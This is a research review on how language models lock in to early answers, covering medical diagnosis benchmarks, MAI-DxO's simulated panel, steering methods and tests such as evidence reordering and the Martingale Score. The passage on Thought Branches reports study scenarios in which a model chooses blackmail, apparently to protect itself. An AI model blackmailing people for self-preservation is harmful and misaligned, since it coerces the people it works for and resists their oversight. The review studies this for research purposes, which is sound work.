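Even at triage, when little was known, o1 had a good list in two thirds of cases. The physicians gained more from the later information, but they had more room to improve. Between triage and admission, the share of cases without a good list fell by 44% for o1, 53% for the first physician and 39% for the second. On this measure, o1 used new evidence about as well as the physicians, although these totals can hide cases where o1 or a physician kept a diagnosis too long.

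Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. Their scores can't show this, because a model that lists one disease too many fails in the same way as a model that lists one too few. The models in CLIMB and VeriDx often listed too many. Rao and colleagues also didn't test any clinicians, and they acknowledge that their study wasn't designed to compare models with people.

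In the 143 published cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis at the top of its list 52% of the time and lower on the list about a quarter of the time. The lower-ranked diagnoses matter for lock-in because a model that gave only its first choice would have left them out, whereas a list keeps them available if the next test result supports them. But neither study compared a prompt that asks for a list with one that does not, so neither shows that writing the list improves the final answer.

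### Five estimates instead of one

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared two ways of asking a model for a number. In the direct format, the model gave one estimate. In the other, it gave five estimates in one response, each with a weight for how likely it thought that estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted average. The main study tested six model configurations on anchoring, hindsight, base rates and two other sources of bias.

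Jhang fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran 45 tests, 11 of which found a reliable effect in some direction. Many of the tests measured biases in the direct answers only, so 11 out of 45 is not a success rate for the five-estimate format. Only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest difference Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were on average 10.7 percentage points further below 100% with five estimates than with one. Estimates can't exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their average. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task fell by 4.2 points with five estimates.

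The anchoring results also went both ways. Jhang showed models a random number that was 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, then calculated:

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect on the model's estimates, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. Asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338. Its estimates after the high number went from about 2.2 times those after the low number to about 1.3 times. But gpt-oss-120b's index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. The format may therefore reduce anchoring in a model that anchors heavily and increase it in one that barely anchors, though two models are not enough to establish that pattern.

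In a small follow-up, Jhang also varied when the model committed to a number. The problems described a situation in prose and asked for a probability that Bayes' rule determines exactly. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | One estimate | Five estimates | One estimate, then five in rising order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9 | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9 | 18.3 | 14.8 |

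Both models did best when they committed to a single estimate first. This goes against the idea behind differential-generation prompts, that a model should consider the alternatives before answering. However, each average covers only four problems, so the result justifies a larger test but not a change to the prompt.

In a later experiment, asking models for weights changed which estimates they wrote and raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

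Jhang's results bear only indirectly on differentials because they concern five estimates of one quantity, not five rival explanations. A model can write those estimates without considering why the first might be wrong, and each can depend on the ones before it because they all come from one response. The experiments do show that asking for more candidates can make an answer worse.

### Mixing several versions of a model

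Another approach creates the alternatives inside the model instead of asking for them in words. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, designed their method for questions that favour one answer, such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" MoLaCE works as follows:

1. Take pairs of prompts that differ only in the view they favour, and use the difference in activations to find a steering direction.
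2. Run the model at seven steering strengths, from −3 to 3.
3. Weight the seven versions according to how closely the new question's activations point along that direction.
4. Average their predictions for the next token, add a token to the answer and repeat.

Kim and Torr compared this with ordinary debate, in which four copies of a model answered, read one another's answers over two rounds and then voted. They tested three small models on questions worded neutrally and then worded to favour each side. The table shows the share of questions each model got right under all three wordings.

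| Benchmark and model | Plain model | Debate | MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Phi-3 Mini | 21% | 0.2% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 30% | 12% | 59% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| MMLU, Phi-3 Mini | 34% | 29% | 54% |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 42% | 50% |
| BoolQ, Phi-3 Mini | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | 56% | 58% | 79% |
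| BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 52% | 69% |

MoLaCE did better than the plain model in eight of nine comparisons, but it made Llama worse on MMLU. Debate lowered the score in seven of the nine. Kim and Torr attribute this to copies of one model sharing the same bias and reinforcing it in each other. That may be part of the reason, but debate also lowered Llama's accuracy on neutrally worded MMLU questions from 63% to 49%, so it seems to have made the answers worse more generally. The TruthfulQA comparison is also uncertain, because most of the debate scores are exact multiples of 1/99, which suggests they come from a small sample of the benchmark's 817 questions.

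With Llama, at least one of the seven steering strengths gave the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with about 35% for the unsteered model. Some of that increase is luck, because seven attempts have more chances to be right than one. But choosing the right answer from the seven was hard, and simple majority voting did much worse than MoLaCE's weighting. A model that lists several hypotheses before answering has the same difficulty choosing among them.

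MoLaCE has two limitations as a remedy for lock-in. It corrects for a slant in the user's question, and Kim and Torr did not test whether it makes a model less likely to stick with its own first guess. All seven versions also continue the same text, so once an answer has begun to favor one side, every version continues from that one-sided text.

### A panel of simulated doctors

The best-known system that keeps several hypotheses open is Microsoft's MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with SDBench, a benchmark that turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step investigations. A model or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically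 asked for it, and another judges the final diagnosis.

In MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates them after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the favourite.
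- **Dr. Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests where they would reveal as much.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the panel's requests are valid and its reasoning consistent.

This covers everything in the sample prompt and adds a standing instruction to consider the opposite. With OpenAI's o3 playing all the roles, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Average cost of investigation |
|---|---|---|
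| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several independent panels, with another to choose the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel's 3.3-point gain over plain o3 was not statistically significant, but its cost saving was. Across models from several developers, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained most. Using several panels gave o3 a statistically significant gain, which fits the case for independent runs. But Nori and colleagues compared the several panels with a single run of plain o3, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

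Microsoft's researchers published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On cases drawn from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital.

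o3 had nearly all of the system's lead over physicians before the panel was added, so the lead is little evidence that keeping several hypotheses helps. In the 2025 preprint, o3 scored 78.6% on the full set with a simple prompt, while physicians working without references scored 19.9% on the 56 newest cases.

### Does the challenger deserve the credit?

Nori and colleagues compared five versions of MAI-DxO that differ in budget, allowed actions and number of panels but share the same underlying structure. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of Dr. Challenger, as an ablation that removed only that role would. The comparison with plain o3 can't isolate it either, because o3's simple prompt also didn't ask for a differential, probabilities or tests that separate hypotheses.

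The evidence that the challenger helps comes from reading individual cases. Nori and colleagues found that, where the panel and the plain model disagreed, the panel often sought contrary evidence and changed direction, while the plain model seemed to anchor on its first impression. They credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The plain model stuck to antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. However, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, when there was hardly a leading diagnosis to challenge.

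A case from the Science study also supports this. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's past stomach surgery and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. GPT-5 may have been locked in to nerve disease, or it may never have generated scurvy as a hypothesis. If it never did, a better list of hypotheses would have helped more than an opponent challenging its answer.

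A direct test would compare the original panel with one that replaces Dr. Challenger with a role that writes as much but has no instruction to object, so that both panels use the same amount of computation. The test should also count the right diagnoses that each panel abandons, because a challenger that objects to everything would lead the panel to correct some wrong diagnoses but could also persuade it to drop right ones.

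## How can lock-in be detected in a new model?

The most direct way to detect lock-in is to give a model the same findings twice, once in stages with an answer after each stage and once all together, and compare its final answers. If the model ends on its early answer more often in the staged version, it is probably giving that answer more weight than the findings justify. This test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can run it on almost any model. Other methods can show when a model settled on an answer or which sentence influenced it, but several of them need access that many commercial providers don't give.

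### What each method can show

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | The raw chain of thought and a way to end it early | When the answer stops changing | Whether the evidence justified settling then |
| Probes | The model's activations and examples to train on | Whether the activations predict the answer before the text reveals it | Whether the model uses that information |
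| Evidence reordering | Answers | Whether early findings count for more than late ones | Whether the model's own answer caused the difference |
| Inserted contrary evidence | Answers, preferably with probabilities | Whether confidence falls as far as it should | Whether a small change reflects attachment or a misreading of the evidence |
| Fresh start | Answers and control over the conversation history | What the same evidence supports without the earlier answers | Why the earlier answers had an effect |

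Forcing answers requires an extra run of the model for every cut, which Scalena and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for routine use. Their probes need less computation but have to be checked on each new model. On the standard mathematics set, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the commitment boundary within two sentences in 92% of chains, compared with only 62% for the Gemma 4 probe.

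*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) provides the cleanest example of reordering. The researchers placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral items in a fixed order. Four model versions, including Qwen3 with thinking on and off, changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. Because the neutral items offered no rival hypothesis, this shows that the models gave early evidence extra weight, but not that they defended a favoured hypothesis.

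Having a fresh copy of the model read the transcript can separate a biased search for evidence from biased weighing of it. In the interviews where Kesmen and colleagues did this, the opening disease first appeared on the copy's list after a median of four questions. An equally severe second disease took eleven, and in 46% of interviews it never appeared before the interviewer stopped, which suggests that the bias was in the interviewer's choice of questions. If a fresh copy picks the second disease from the same transcript while the original model stays with the first, the original is probably weighing the evidence badly.

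Starting over removes everything the model wrote, whereas Kumaran and colleagues hid only its answer. They also tested why Gemma 3 is less likely to change its answer when that answer is visible. The effect disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model: Gemma 3 changed it in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. When they replaced the model's answer to a trivial question with a wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers. So the model was not simply copying the visible answer, although it might copy more on harder questions.

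### When the provider hides the reasoning

If a provider hides the chain of thought or shows only a summary, researchers can't cut it short or restart it from a chosen sentence. Forcing an answer partway through a summary would test text that the model never reasoned with. Researchers also can't use probes unless the provider gives them access to the model's activations.

Tests that reorder the evidence, add contrary evidence or start the model afresh still work without token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues could not get these probabilities for o1-preview, so they recorded only whether it changed its answer. Researchers can also ask a model to state a probability, or repeat a question and count how often it gives each answer. Repetition is only a rough guide to confidence, because a model that assigns a diagnosis a probability of 0.7 may name it every time.

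Hidden reasoning also complicates staged tests because the provider may pass it from one turn to the next. If so, the model may be relying on that reasoning and not on its visible answer. Researchers who don't know whether the reasoning is passed on can measure the combined effect of the reasoning and the answer, but can't separate them.

### The closest published test

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models. In one version, the models saw the question first and could answer, wait or revise as the pieces arrived. In another, they saw the question only after the last piece. The table shows four of the models' accuracy on the 600 cases from medical licensing exams.

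| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The first three models often answered too soon but almost fully recovered. Med42-70B, a medical language model, finished about 11 points lower when it could answer early, possibly because of lock-in.

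However, the two versions differ in more than early answers. When the question comes last, the model can't use it to pick out relevant details as it reads. The exam cases also weren't designed to mislead, so they contained little that would push a strong model toward a wrong answer.

### A protocol for a new model

The protocol below is a synthesis of these designs and the controls from earlier experiments.

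1. Write at least 200 unrelated cases, each with two possible answers, H1 and H2. The early findings should favour H1 and the full evidence should favour H2. Use known likelihood ratios or independent expert ratings to set the strength of each finding.
2. In separate conversations, show the model the early findings alone and then the contrary findings alone. Keep the cases where it picks H1 from the former and recognizes that the latter favour H2.
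3. Run each case in four versions, with the question and both options visible from the start:
   - in stages, with an answer after each stage
   - in stages, with the model restating the new findings instead of answering
   - all at once, in the same order
   - all at once, in reverse order
4. Make a control copy of each case, with neutral findings of similar length in place of the contrary ones. The model should stay with H1 in these copies.
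5. Run every version several times in new conversations, shuffle the option labels, and take the most common final answer for each case.
6. Compare the versions case by case, using comparisons chosen in advance.

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Compare | With | To isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Stages with answers | Stages without answers | Attachment to the model's own answers |
| All at once | All at once, reversed | Order |
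| Stages without answers | All at once | The effect of spreading findings over several messages |
| Stages with answers | All at once | Total carry-over from working in stages |

The model gives too much weight to early findings if H1 wins more often when its evidence comes first, and to late findings if H1 wins more often when its evidence comes last.

### A worked example

Suppose a model ends on H1 in 70 of 200 cases when it answers in stages and in 40 when it sees everything at once. These invented results might break down as follows:

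| | All at once: H1 | All at once: H2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stages: H1 | 32 | 38 | 70 |
| In stages: H2 | 8 | 122 | 130 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Only the 46 cases with different answers matter for the comparison:

carry-over = (38 − 8) / 200 = 15 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 21 points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, checks whether the changes could have split 38 to 8 by chance:

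McNemar statistic = (38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The model ends on H1 with or without staging in 32 cases, so staging can't be the only cause of those errors. Counting every final H1 as lock-in would give 70 cases and greatly overstate the effect.

The 15 points also may not all come from attachment to an answer. Suppose the model ends on H1 in 48 cases when it works in stages without answering along the way. The best estimate is then that the model's own answers added 22 cases, or 11 points, and that spreading out the findings added the other 4 points.

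### Changing a single word

Researchers can get an even tighter comparison by choosing the model's first answer for it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 open models. Each conversation contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, then an answer presented as the model's own, then a different question about the same thing. The effect of the first answer was:

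coupling = log-odds of "yes" after an earlier "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after an earlier "no"

The two conversations differed by one token, so only that token could have caused the difference in later answers. But it is reasonable for the first answer to have some influence on later ones, because in the main experiment the models answered as a randomly chosen survey respondent, and the first answer revealed something about that person's opinions.

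To test for lock-in, researchers could insert either H1 or H2 as the model's first diagnosis, then give it the same findings in both cases. They should use the system prompt (the standing instructions) that the model will have in practice. In one of Armstrong's models, changing only this prompt reversed how the model used its earlier answer.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

With an open model, researchers can also find out which sentence in a chain of thought led to H1. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, keep the chain up to a chosen sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They do the same from just before the sentence, and count only the continuations where the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. They then calculate:

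importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with the sentence)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

Resampling can reveal turning points that forced answers miss. In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits instead of four. In its 13th sentence, it decided to convert the number step by step, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a large jump in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers didn't because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

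The method requires a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per chain. Bogdan and colleagues' main analysis covered only 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model. To study lock-in, researchers could test only the sentence that first names H1. Even if that sentence makes H1 much more likely, they would still need to show that the evidence didn't justify the increase.

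Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can restate it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain of thought. They used scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, apparently to protect itself. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, so they look more like rationalization than the cause of the decision.

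Macar and colleagues also tested whether adding a doubt or an ethical concern would discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had much smaller effects on the decision than sentences sampled from the model at that point in its reasoning. A model may therefore ignore a handwritten objection to H1 because the text doesn't fit its reasoning, not because it is locked in.

In another experiment, they took reasoning that a model had written after a misleading hint and copied it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Researchers could do the same with reasoning that a model wrote after seeing only the early findings, to test whether the text alone makes the model favor H1 in a new conversation.

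### The martingale test

A rational reasoner can't predict from its present belief which way that belief will change next. If a doctor expects the next test to make her more confident on average, she should be more confident already. Suppose she gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.60, and a test has an even chance of raising it to 0.80. The other result must lower it to 0.40 to keep the average at 0.60. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

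He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that doesn't require the right answers. They fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × present belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. For example, with a score of 0.10, the expected change from a belief of 0.9 is 0.08 higher than from a belief of 0.1.

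The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasts, debatable opinions and decisions about whether to accept research papers. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated the model's belief. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt that used a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Forecasts were less accurate when the score was further from zero.

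These results are less conclusive than they look. One prompt told the models to stick to their initial view, which should have raised the score sharply. But the average was 0.082 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, and all three negative scores came from that prompt. A positive score could also come from a change in wording. If a model opens cautiously and ends firmly, a judge may infer beliefs of 0.6 and then 0.9 even if the model was equally sure throughout.

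Errors in reading beliefs can distort the score in the other direction. If a judge happens to read one belief too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so the model will seem to have overreacted. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, showed this with a simulated rational agent. The usual method gave it a score of −0.035 when they added reading errors. Their corrected version gave 0.002, which was not reliably different from zero:

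corrected M = Cov(next change, previous belief) / Cov(present belief, previous belief)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The correction works if the judge's errors at different steps are independent, because the error in the previous reading then doesn't affect the next change. It would not remove the bias of a judge that consistently reads cautious text as doubt.

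Akke and colleagues then tested five frontier models that chose laboratory experiments in batches and saw the results. The scores were negative even after the correction, which means the models overreacted to new data. Random reading errors push the score down, so they can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores. A more likely reason for the difference is that He and colleagues studied models reasoning without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues supplied new results at every step.

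The martingale test can also miss lock-in, because a model that ignores all evidence never changes its belief and so gets a perfect score of zero. The cases from the protocol above are unsuitable for this test because their later findings always favour H2. Even a rational reasoner's belief in H1 would fall predictably, which would look like overreaction. The test needs questions chosen without regard to which way the later evidence points.

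### Confounds

If a question is easy enough for a model to answer from the question alone, the model will seem to commit early and to ignore changes to its reasoning. Garcia recommends first checking that the model does clearly better with the reasoning than without it. In the staged protocol, the check on the early findings removes cases where the model already picks H2.

When a reasoning chain in the prompt states its answer, small models often copy it. Garcia therefore recommends noting where each chain states its answer and corrupting every part of the chain in turn. Researchers who hide a model's earlier diagnosis also have to remove every sentence that repeats it.

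A model interrupted while reasoning can give a partial result as its answer, as happened in the addition experiments. Measuring only the first token of an answer creates another problem, because two answers such as 12 and 17 may start with the same token. Scalena and colleagues discarded chains with such overlaps, but letting the model complete its answer also avoids the problem.

In He and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's estimates of the model's beliefs, based on its written reasoning, correlated with two human readers' estimates at 0.88 and 0.72. GPT-4o and the human readers interpreted the text similarly, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a balanced rationalization could mislead them all.

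A test can have many runs but too few independent items, because ten runs of one case count as only one item. Repeated runs are still necessary because a model's results can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. At that setting, Laban and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs of the same multi-message task. The 200 cases in the worked example are enough to detect a 15-point effect but not a small one. If answers differed between versions as often as in that example, researchers would need about 700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

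Testing many models also produces more false alarms. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compared 12 models' accuracy on medical cases written in a clinical voice with their accuracy in each of two other voices, which required 24 McNemar tests. It used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Across all 24 tests, that lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002, and 23 of the differences were still significant.
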